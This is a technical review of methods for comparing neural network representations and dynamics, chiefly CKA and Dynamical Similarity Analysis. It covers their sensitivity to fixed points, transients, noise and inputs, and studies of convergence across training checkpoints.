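Subtracting each system's fixed point from its states makes the rows recorded after it settles zero, so they add nothing to the sums in the score. Recording for longer after both systems have settled therefore doesn't change the score. This method requires a good estimate of each fixed point, and the last recorded state is a poor estimate if the network is still moving.

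Averaging each trajectory over time also produces one row per input, and it has the same weakness. Micheli, Gallicchio and Tomen (2026), in *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics*, did this with random recurrent networks of spiking neurons, in which only the output layer learns. They used CKA to measure how well the average states matched the inputs' class labels, and compared neurons that resonate at particular frequencies with ordinary leaky ones. To check whether the result depended on the transient, they discarded the first half of each trajectory. On a digit-recognition task, this changed the score from 0.271 to 0.272 for the resonant neurons and from 0.214 to 0.220 for the leaky ones. On another task, FordA, the resonant network's score fell from 0.040 to 0.030 but stayed well above the leaky network's.

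Micheli and colleagues note, however, that averaging partly cancels the oscillations that distinguish resonant neurons. On the digit task, a classifier that read the final state instead of the average was 93.6% accurate with resonant neurons and 67.0% accurate with leaky ones, a much wider gap than one would expect from the CKA scores.

Stacking and averaging both ignore the order of the time steps. If we shuffled the time steps of both networks in the same way, the rows of the two stacked matrices would still correspond and CKA would not change. But the order determines whether a state is approaching a fixed point, circling it or leaving it.

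### Comparing the rules instead of the states

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, designed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to use the order in which a network's states occur. DSA uses recordings from two networks to estimate a rule for how each network's state moves from one step to the next, then measures how different the two rules are.

**Delay embedding.** Each row of data contains the current state together with several earlier ones. This helps because the current recording may not determine what comes next. If we record only one of the two units in the spiral system, for example, the same value can occur on the way up and on the way down. Two consecutive values are enough to tell which. If $x_t$ is the unit's distance from its final value, then

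$$x_{t+1} = 1.56\,x_t - 0.81\,x_{t-1}$$

holds exactly at every step, even though the other unit is missing from the recording. Delays also help with nonlinear rules. Under suitable conditions, a nonlinear system looks almost linear when we describe it with enough variables, and past states are an easy source of extra variables.

The delay-embedded data can have hundreds or thousands of columns, so the method keeps only the $k$ directions with the most variance. It rescales these to equal variance, then uses linear regression to find the $k \times k$ transition matrix $A$ that best predicts each row from the one before.

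The rescaling would turn the box of stable states from the earlier example back into a cube, so the stretch that lowered linear CKA to 0.70 doesn't affect DSA, as long as DSA keeps all the relevant directions.

**Comparing the matrices.** Two networks can follow the same rule in different coordinates. DSA therefore searches for the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings the two matrices closest together:

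$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C \in O(k)} \left\| A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \right\|_F.$$

Here $O(k)$ is the set of all rotations and reflections in $k$ dimensions. The matrix $C$ appears twice because the rule's input and output both need translating. $C^{-1}$ translates a state of the first network into the coordinates of the second, $A_y$ moves it forward one step, and $C$ translates the result back. No simple formula gives the best $C$, so Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent, which usually levels off after about 200 iterations.

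### Fast, slow and spiral again

For the fast and slow systems we know the true transition matrices, $0.5I$ and $0.95I$, so we can skip the fitting. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change a multiple of the identity matrix, because $CIC^{-1} = I$. The distance is therefore

$$\left\| 0.5I - 0.95I \right\|_F = 0.45\sqrt{2} = 0.64$$

in two dimensions. CKA between the final states of these systems is exactly 1, so DSA detects a difference that CKA can't.

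DSA also has an angular version, which measures the angle between the two matrices, each treated as a long vector. The three systems give the following results:

| Pair | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow | 0.64 | 0° |
| Fast and spiral | 0.75 | 30° |
| Slow and spiral | 0.68 | 30° |

The angle between the fast and slow systems is zero because one matrix is a multiple of the other, so the angular version can miss a difference in speed completely. Ostrow and colleagues used it in several experiments on the layout of fixed points, where speed was not in question, but the distance is the better measure for studying convergence.

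DSA distance isn't proportional to the difference in convergence time. Two-dimensional systems with contraction rates of 0.50 and 0.54 are 0.057 apart, and so are systems with rates of 0.95 and 0.99. The first pair takes 7 and 8 steps to cover 99% of the distance to the fixed point, while the second pair takes 90 and 459. If we recorded only every tenth step, the distance between the second pair would grow to 0.43, and the first pair would become almost indistinguishable. A DSA distance therefore needs to come with the sampling interval, and convergence times are worth reporting too.

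### The original tests

Ostrow and colleagues compared DSA with the Procrustes distance, which depends only on geometry. They trained 240 recurrent networks of 50 units on the three-bit memory task that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used. The Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, as CKA had in the earlier study. Under DSA the networks mixed together, with distances close to zero, and a classifier using these distances identified the architecture little better than chance. DSA should give this result if all the networks solve the task with the same arrangement of stable states.

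Another test, closer to the problem of fixed points, used three types of small, noisy network that model how a brain might accumulate evidence for a decision. One type had two stable states, one had a line of stable states, and one had a single stable fixed point. For two of the types, the researchers used inputs optimised to make the average trajectories indistinguishable from those of the third. They simulated 100 networks of each type, with 200 noisy trajectories per network. DSA separated the three types almost perfectly, but the Procrustes distance did not.

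The comparison somewhat favours DSA, because the Procrustes distance was computed only on the average trajectories, which were the same by design. DSA used the individual noisy trajectories, and the noise made the task possible. Each random push moves the state away from the average path, and the state's later movement shows whether the rule pulls it back. A geometric method that also used the variation between trials might have separated some of the types.

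The remaining tests used a model of the brain's head-direction system, in which a bump of activity moves around a ring. Bending the ring out of shape left the DSA distance between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance grew. Removing enough neurons to open a gap in the ring turned it into a line of stable states. The second test started with a wide gap and narrowed it, keeping the number of neurons in the final network the same. The DSA distance from the starting network stayed close to zero until the gap had almost closed, then jumped to nearly a right angle.

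These tests are good evidence that DSA can detect different kinds of stability, but weaker evidence that it can rank networks by how quickly they settle, because none of the tests varied the speed of convergence alone.

### An independent test against CKA

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared DSA with CKA and the Procrustes distance. They began with trajectories from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. They added different random noise to two copies of the same trajectory, then halved the noise repeatedly. A good measure should depend on the shared trajectory and not on the noise, so its value should hardly change. Over 1,400 comparisons, the value changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA.

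Guilhot and colleagues also mixed in a second trajectory and gradually removed it, expecting the measured difference to fall in a straight line. All three measures came close, with $R^2$ values of 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA. They call DSA's advantage very slight. DSA also gave the highest dissimilarity for two noisy copies of the same trajectory, which should have scored zero, so its raw values are hard to interpret without a baseline.

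The difference was larger in trained networks. Guilhot and colleagues used a task that combines several simpler ones, such as remembering a stimulus over a delay and choosing the weaker of two signals. Earlier work had found that recurrent networks solve such a task by reusing the dynamics they learned for its parts. Guilhot and colleagues therefore trained groups of networks on all, some or none of the parts, and compared each network with one trained freely on the full task. Each group had 72 networks, and every comparison paired networks with the same settings.

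Untrained networks were expected to differ most from the reference, followed by partly pretrained networks and then fully pretrained ones. Only DSA produced this order. CKA and the Procrustes distance showed no meaningful differences between the groups. However, DSA didn't distinguish networks that had practised a smaller share of the parts from those that had practised a larger share.

Guilhot and colleagues asked whether networks with more similar dynamics also perform more similarly. Across 3,456 comparisons during training, a larger DSA distance went with a larger gap in accuracy, while neither of the other measures showed the expected relationship. The DSA relationship was statistically clear but explained only 12% of the variation. Accuracy is also a crude summary of a computation, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons.

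Finally, Guilhot and colleagues applied DSA to Mamba, a newer type of recurrent model, and the expected order disappeared. Untrained Mamba models were about as similar to the reference as trained ones, and partly pretrained models were more similar to it than fully pretrained ones. The only group that stood out had learned the full task by changing only its input weights. The researchers suggest that Mamba's internal dynamics are rich enough from the start, so training mainly adjusts how later layers use them.

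That is an interesting hypothesis, but Guilhot and colleagues interpret similar failures differently. They counted it against CKA when it didn't produce the expected order in ordinary recurrent networks, but treated DSA's failure to produce that order in Mamba as a discovery about Mamba. There was some reason to trust DSA by then, but it could also be missing something in an unfamiliar architecture. They do say that the result needs confirmation. One test would be to freeze Mamba's internal dynamics at their random starting values, train only the later layers, and see whether the model still learns the task.

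### A settled recording has no dynamics in it

DSA can also saturate. Suppose we start recording after two noiseless networks have settled. Every state is then followed by an identical state, so the best transition matrix is the identity, whatever the true rule is. Both networks get the same matrix, and the DSA distance between them is zero. DSA can compare how networks approach their fixed points only if the recording includes some of the approach.

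Including the transient isn't always enough for DSA to recover the dynamics. DSA fits a single matrix to the trajectories for all inputs together, and long settled tails pull this matrix towards the identity. For example, suppose the fast and slow systems both start from zero and settle at a different value for each input. Fitting each system's rule to 100 steps without delays gives 1.003 for the fast system, whose true contraction rate is 0.5, and 1.007 for the slow one, whose true rate is 0.95.

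Adding one delay solves this problem in principle, because both systems exactly satisfy

$$h_{t+1} = (1 + r)\,h_t - r\,h_{t-1}.$$

But the fit can recover $r$ only from the changes between steps. In a recording of 1,000 steps of the fast system, these changes make up less than 0.1% of the variance, so the method may discard them when it keeps only the directions with the most variance. Cutting off the settled tail or subtracting each input's final state helps, as it does with stacked CKA.

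When a network has settled at a fixed point, we can create a new transient by perturbing its state and recording the return. Noise inside a network perturbs the state continuously, but most artificial networks run without noise, so researchers have to add perturbations or start the network from several different states.

Looped language models are also difficult to compare because their trajectories are short. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays for the memory task. Ouro makes only four passes, so each row can include at most two earlier states, although every token supplies another trajectory. Running more passes would give more data, but from passes the model doesn't normally make.

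### Noise and inputs can look like dynamics

Unlike noise inside the network, noise in the recording changes the measured states without changing the real ones, so successive states look less related than they are. If half of the measured variance is recording noise, fitting the slow system without delays gives a rate of about $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$, even after we subtract the fixed points. This makes the slow system look slightly faster than the fast one. Delays reduce the error because several noisy measurements together determine the state better than one does.

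Inputs can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a network has no memory, and its state at each step is a copy of its latest input. If the input changes slowly, with each value equal to 0.95 times the last plus a small random change, the fitted rate is 0.95. The network would then look identical under DSA to a slow system that does retain its past.

When we know the inputs $u_t$, we can fit $h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t$ and compare only the matrices $A$. The estimates are reliable if the inputs vary enough to separate their effect from that of $h_t$. If a network receives the same input on every pass, $B u_t$ is constant within each trajectory, and we can remove it by subtracting that input's fixed point from the states. Giving both networks the same inputs controls for them less well, because the networks can respond to them differently.

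### How many delays, and how many dimensions?

The results also depend on the number of delays and on the rank $k$. Ostrow and colleagues used 10 to 100 delays and ranks from 50 to 1,000 across their four main tests. They recommend trying a range of settings and choosing those that predict the data well, but good prediction doesn't guarantee that the distances between networks are stable.

The scale of the distance depends on the rank, so distances from fits of different rank aren't directly comparable. For example, the transition matrices $0.5I$ and $0.95I$ are $0.45\sqrt{k}$ apart in $k$ dimensions, which is 0.64 for $k = 2$ and 4.5 for $k = 100$.

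In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) introduced fastDSA, a version that chooses the rank automatically. It estimates how large the directions due to noise should be and discards any direction smaller than that. FastDSA correctly found a rank of 3 for a three-dimensional Lorenz system spread across 128 recorded units. But it tends to keep too many directions when there is very little or no noise, as in noiseless artificial networks, because it then has no noise level to measure. It also uses the larger of the two ranks for each pair of systems, so researchers who compare many pairs should check whether a difference in distance comes from a change of rank.

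fastDSA is meant mainly to save time. One comparison with the original method, DSA, took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor. At 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs of the 240 memory networks would take about ten days. Behrad and colleagues replaced DSA's search for the best rotation with three faster alternatives and report speed-ups of about 15 times in the head-direction tests, with much the same results.

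Their experiments also show that the original search can miss the best rotation. They generated pairs of matrices that were exact rotations of each other, so the true distance was zero, and counted how often each method found it. Their recommended method, Landing, succeeded more often than the original at all matrix sizes tested. Missing the best rotation makes the distance too large, so some of the differences DSA reports between similar networks may come from an incomplete search.

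A cheaper alternative is to compare only the eigenvalues of the two transition matrices, which give the long-run rates of growth or decay. This can miss differences in the transient. In the previous section, we met a two-unit system whose distance from its fixed point doubles on the first step before it shrinks. Its matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both eigenvalues are 0.5, the same as for the fast system. An eigenvalue comparison gives a distance of 0, while the DSA distance between the true matrices is 2. Behrad and colleagues found something similar in simulations. FastDSA separated two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues, but an eigenvalue-based method struggled to. It was also less sensitive to the change from a line to a ring, especially in noisy recordings, whereas fastDSA detected the change even when the noise was stronger than the signal.

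### The same dynamics with different content

Two networks can have a DSA distance of zero and still represent different things. Suppose both have the transition matrix $0.5I$, but one settles in a state that depends on an animal's species and the other in a state that depends on its colour. Their states approach the fixed points in the same way, so the DSA distance is zero. If species and colour are unrelated in the inputs, the CKA similarity between the final states is close to zero.

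In the memory task, DSA would not distinguish a network that stored every bit correctly from one that stored the opposite of every bit, because both would have eight stable states and move between them in the same way. Ostrow and colleagues therefore recommend using DSA together with a measure of geometry. CKA would not detect this error either, because reversing the sign of every activation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. We would also have to check the networks' outputs.

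## Do similar final representations mean that two training runs went the same way?

Training also produces a trajectory, whose steps are checkpoints, copies of the network saved partway through training. Running the same inputs through every checkpoint gives one representation matrix for each. Two runs can follow very different trajectories and still end with the same representations. For example, two classifiers that have reached complete neural collapse have a similarity score of 1 on their training examples, whatever path their weights took.

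Unlike the fast, slow and spiral systems, which all shared one fixed point per input, training can end in many different places. If two runs end in different places, CKA between their final checkpoints can detect the difference.

### Scoring each checkpoint against the last

Researchers usually find out when a layer settles by comparing it at each checkpoint with the same layer at the final checkpoint. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) used projection-weighted CCA to do this for recurrent networks trained to predict text. Layers near the input approached their final representations earlier than layers near the output did, a pattern known as bottom-up convergence.

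Morcos and colleagues also found that many of the directions CCA compares kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off, while those that settled early stayed stable. They took the unstable directions to be noise that the network doesn't need, so they gave more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. In a deeper network, weighting all directions equally instead gave noticeably different convergence curves. CKA weights directions by their variance, so its curve can also level off while low-variance directions are still changing.

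*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used linear CKA to compare layers during training with their final state in five Pythia language models. The models had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and all were trained for 143,000 steps. After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final state was 0.7 for the largest model's attention layers and 0.8 for its feed-forward layers, compared with about 0.5 for the two smallest models. Earlier layers again converged first.

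The paper describes nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by that point. This seems too strong, because a CKA of 0.8 still leaves an angle of 37° between the two Gram matrices. In a further analysis, Diehl Martinez and colleagues counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. A CKA of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of 63°.

Like the similarity curves for looped models, this curve has to end at 1, so the choice of last checkpoint can determine the apparent settling time. Suppose that a layer has one unit, whose centred activations turn by 10° every time the number of training steps doubles, so the layer never settles. If training stops at step 100,000, the checkpoint at step 20,000 (20% of training) has a CKA of 0.84 with the last one. If training continues to step 1,000,000, the checkpoint at step 20,000 scores only 0.31, and the checkpoint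 at step 200,000 (now 20% of training) scores 0.84.

As with loops, changing the reference is an easy check. If the settling time halves when we use a reference from halfway through training, the layer was probably still moving.

A falling learning rate can also make a representation look settled. Many training schedules lower the learning rate gradually, so each update changes the weights less. The representation may then stop changing because the updates have become tiny, and it might start changing again if the learning rate went back up.

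### Why do the curves level off so early?

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared pairs of image networks that had the same architecture but different random seeds, using four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. After each epoch, they rotated one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the correlation. Most of the alignment between the networks appeared in the first epoch, long before their accuracy peaked.

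Two networks can stay equally similar to each other while both continue to change, so this result alone isn't evidence that either has settled. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also compared checkpoints with a fully trained network. These scores also rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off. The researchers warn that their measures may miss later changes that matter for the task.

They conclude that shared images and architecture drive most of the alignment, and that the final solution to the task contributes less. The timing of the alignment is only weak evidence for this, because a network can learn a lot about the task in one pass through ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images. Better evidence is that networks trained without labels also aligned mostly in the first epoch.

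An older experiment by Morcos and colleagues suggests that labels do matter in later layers. They trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or a fixed random shuffle of them. Early layers were equally similar within both groups. In later layers, the true-label networks were much more similar to each other than the shuffled-label networks were, and the shuffled-label networks were no more similar to each other than to the true-label networks. The experiment compared fully trained networks, so the labels may have had their effect after the first epoch.

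The representations of small language models can also seem to settle early in training. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only arbitrary city codes, never coordinates. Park reports that their representations were essentially fixed after about 15% of training, although accuracy kept rising.

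The evidence for this is a set of plots showing the main directions of variation at six checkpoints, three of them from the first 15% of training. The plots can show that the overall arrangement of the cities has stopped changing, but each city's representation has 256 dimensions, and the plots would miss small changes outside the directions they show. Those changes could account for some of the later gains in accuracy, as could changes in the last layer, since the plots come from the layer before it.

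CKA between a network's layers can fall during training. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained a vision transformer for 100 epochs and computed CKA between all pairs of its layers at each stage, using 1,000 images. The average fell rapidly at first and then levelled off, though neighbouring layers remained similar. They interpret the fall as layers becoming more specialised. This is plausible, but they studied only one model, and CKA doesn't measure what each layer does. The layers could also keep changing together while the average stays level.

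Researchers who train a network on a series of tasks measure a different kind of settling. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, trained image networks on 50 tasks in sequence. After each task, they tested how well a new linear classifier could solve the first task using a layer's features. Its accuracy fell over about the first ten tasks, then levelled off. This happened sooner in layers near the output and later in wider networks. The times are approximate because Kim and colleagues estimated them from the first peak of a smooth curve fitted to noisy results.

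The paper calls the level part of the curve "saturation", meaning that forgetting has stopped getting worse. The features may still be changing. The paper's theory assumes that the activations for the first task keep moving away from their original values at a roughly constant rate. The quantity that levels off is an upper bound on the mismatch that remains after the best linear transformation.

### The same digits in a different order

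In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether networks with different training histories end up alike. Each experiment used a pair of small convolutional networks with identical starting weights. One learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs, then 5 to 9 for another ten. The other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

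Networks tend to forget earlier tasks, so without this shared phase the two networks might differ only because they had most recently seen different digits. Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behaviour once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The difference in representation was 1 minus linear CKA, averaged over the last convolutional layer and the layer before the output.

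| Stage of shared training | Pairs | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Shortfall of CKA | Different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matched checkpoint | 16 of 20 | at most 0.2 | 0.139 | 3.06% |
| 10,000 updates | 20 | 0.25 | 0.153 | 2.74% |
| 50,000 updates | 5 | 0.18 | 0.190 | 2.93% |

The shortfall didn't fade with more training. The two opening phases took about 4,700 updates in total, and the longest shared phase was more than ten times as long. If both networks had been approaching the same fixed point, the shortfall should have shrunk towards zero. Instead, in the five pairs that Mutlu followed to 50,000 updates, it rose from 0.153 to 0.190. With so few pairs, the rise could be chance, and Mutlu doesn't claim that the shortfall keeps growing.

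CKA is far from saturated here. Its shortfall of 0.153 from 1 corresponds to an angle of about 32° between Gram matrices. Accuracy is close to its maximum and almost equal for the two networks, but they made mostly different mistakes. After 10,000 updates, they misclassified 1.40% and 1.52% of images on average. If they never made errors on the same image, they would disagree on 2.92% of images, and they actually disagreed on 2.74%. Assuming that these figures cover the same test images, both networks were wrong on at most 0.18% of them.

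Mutlu also checked whether either network had lost information about the digits. New linear classifiers, trained on the frozen activations with 500 examples per digit, performed almost equally well on both networks, differing by 0.09 percentage points. With only 50 examples per digit, they did 0.58 points better on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. Both networks therefore contained the information, but it was slightly easier to learn from in one.

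In another control, both opening phases included all ten digits, upright in one phase and rotated by 90° in the other. All five pairs matched in behaviour, with a shortfall of 0.162. The effect therefore doesn't depend on learning different classes at different times.

Finally, Mutlu tested whether the activation function affects how long the difference lasts. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and its incoming weights then receive no training signal from that input. A leaky ReLU unit lets a small signal through. At a learning rate of 0.04, the shortfall after 50,000 updates was 0.155 with ordinary units and 0.115 with leaky ones, and leaky units had the smaller shortfall in all five pairs. This fits the idea that inactive units help preserve old differences, but the result was not significant in the usual statistical tests. The learning rate seems to matter about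 as much, since raising it to 0.05 with ordinary units increased the shortfall to 0.190.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and handwritten digits are an easy task, but the experiment shows that CKA does not always saturate after long training. CKA can detect that two networks have different histories, at least when their starting weights and later training are the same.

### One changed weight can separate two runs

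It is less clear that CKA detected the order of the digits. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that much smaller differences can also send training runs to different places. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen moment and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both versions identically, with the same random choices of images and image distortions.

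Changing a single weight at the start was enough to separate the final networks. Kwok and colleagues measured the separation by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recording how far the training loss rose along the way. This rise is called a loss barrier. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not remove the barrier, so the networks probably weren't just relabelled copies of each other.

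The sensitivity faded quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes after just 0.5% of training, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, caused any barrier. Earlier and larger changes also led to larger angles between the final representations, as computed from CKA. Even pairs without a barrier had angles above zero.

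Pretrained networks were generally more stable, but more pretraining didn't always make them more so. On some language tasks, the versions of BERT with the longest pretraining separated the most during fine-tuning. The early period of sensitivity therefore isn't a stage that every network leaves permanently.

Reversing the order of two groups of digits is a much larger change than altering one weight. Mutlu's pairs might have separated just as far after any substantial difference in early training, such as learning the digit groups in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. Mutlu reports no such comparison. If pairs that differed only in shuffling had a similar CKA shortfall, CKA would be detecting only that the runs had separated. A much smaller shortfall would be good evidence that the order itself has a lasting effect.

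The size of a final difference therefore does not reliably indicate the size of its cause. A tiny change early in training can grow, while a larger one made later may have little effect on the final result.

### Following individual features

Even if CKA shows how much a layer has changed, it can't identify which features changed. Suppose a layer represents 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance, and training replaces five of them with unrelated ones. With many inputs, CKA between the old and new layers is 0.95, whichever five features the network lost.

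In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tried to track individual features. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. For each layer and checkpoint they studied, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations by combining a few features from a larger set, here 960. They then looked for features from different layers and checkpoints that ranked the test images in a similar order.

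Features sometimes moved between layers, mostly early in training and mostly towards the input. In the most affected parts of the network, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most 4% of the features from any layer and checkpoint moved towards the output. Of the active features Järve and colleagues classified, 8% responded mainly to one class at epoch 1, and 33% did at epoch 300.

Järve and colleagues also found that features in deeper layers became stable sooner, counting a feature as stable if it stayed in roughly the same layer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the bottom-up convergence found by Morcos and colleagues, who measured how close a layer was to its final representation. A deep layer could keep the same features while changing their strength, which would lower its CKA with the final checkpoint.

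Feature tracking is also uncertain, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features, and a feature may seem to disappear when an autoencoder has only failed to find it. To reduce this uncertainty, Järve and colleagues also applied each autoencoder to the activations from other layers and checkpoints, and used whichever method gave the better match. Tests with several training runs would show which movements are typical.

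### Comparing the dynamics of training

The methods described so far compare representations at particular checkpoints. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas et al., 2023) instead compares how the weights change during training. Like DSA, its method fits a linear rule, but it fits the rule to a record of the weights and compares only the rule's eigenvalues. Renumbering a network's units leaves these eigenvalues unchanged, so the method can compare runs whose weights don't correspond one to one.

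Redman and colleagues consider two training processes equivalent if an invertible map $h$ translates each step of one into a step of the other:

$$h(T_1(x)) = T_2(h(x)).$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two update rules. Near a stable fixed point, equivalent processes are guaranteed to have the same eigenvalues only if the translation between them is smooth. In one dimension, for example, $h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,|x|^{1/13.5}$ turns the fast system into the slow one, because $0.5^{1/13.5} \approx 0.95$. This map is continuous and invertible, but it is infinitely steep at zero and therefore not smooth there. If we allowed such maps, we would have to call the two systems equivalent despite their very different speeds.

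As a test, Redman and colleagues compared two optimisation methods already known to be equivalent, although their paths and losses look different. The two methods' eigenvalues overlapped closely with each other, but not with those of an unrelated method. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, they pooled the eigenvalues of two methods and repeatedly split them into two random groups. For the equivalent methods, the random groups were at least as far apart as the real ones in 25% of the splits. In comparisons with the unrelated method, they never were.

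The results for neural networks are more tentative:

- **Width.** Networks with 5 hidden units had visibly different eigenvalues from networks with 40, and networks with 10 units were closer to the wider group. But 55% of random divisions were at least as far apart as the groups with 5 and 40 units, so this test gives no evidence of a difference.
- **Architecture.** LeNet and ResNet-20, two convolutional networks, differed during their first 400 updates. Redman and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but LeNet trained on handwritten digits and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, so the data could also be responsible.
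- **Delayed generalisation.** Some transformers learn their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. Holding the overall size of the weights constant prevented this delay. The eigenvalues of networks with and without the constraint differed within the first 100 updates, when their test losses were still almost the same. However, the constraint directly alters the update rule, so the dynamics could differ from the start even if this had nothing to do with grokking.

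Redman and colleagues also found networks with different starting weights but nearly identical eigenvalues. Such networks may learn in the same way and still end with different representations.

Random batches and changing learning rates make training hard to describe with one fixed rule, so the fitted rule describes average behaviour over the recorded period. As with DSA, the results depend on choices such as the number of delays. The recording also has to include the period before the weights settle.

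### What can we infer from the final checkpoints?

High CKA between final checkpoints isn't evidence that the training was the same. Park also trained models on pairs of geometric tasks. Models with no task in common had an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, while models trained on the same pair from different random starts scored at least 0.89. We could infer little from a score around 0.85 about which tasks the models had learned, although it would be good evidence that they arranged the cities similarly.

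A low score is more informative if the researcher has controlled everything else. Two networks that start from identical weights and receive the same updates, with no randomness in the computation, must end in the same state, so any difference between them is evidence that something in the training differed. Without those controls, different starting weights alone could explain a low score.

To find out what happened during training, we need checkpoints from the period when most of the change happens. Pythia includes checkpoints from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then from every 1,000 steps. Kapoor and colleagues had one checkpoint per epoch, so they could see that most of the alignment arose in the first epoch, but not when within it.
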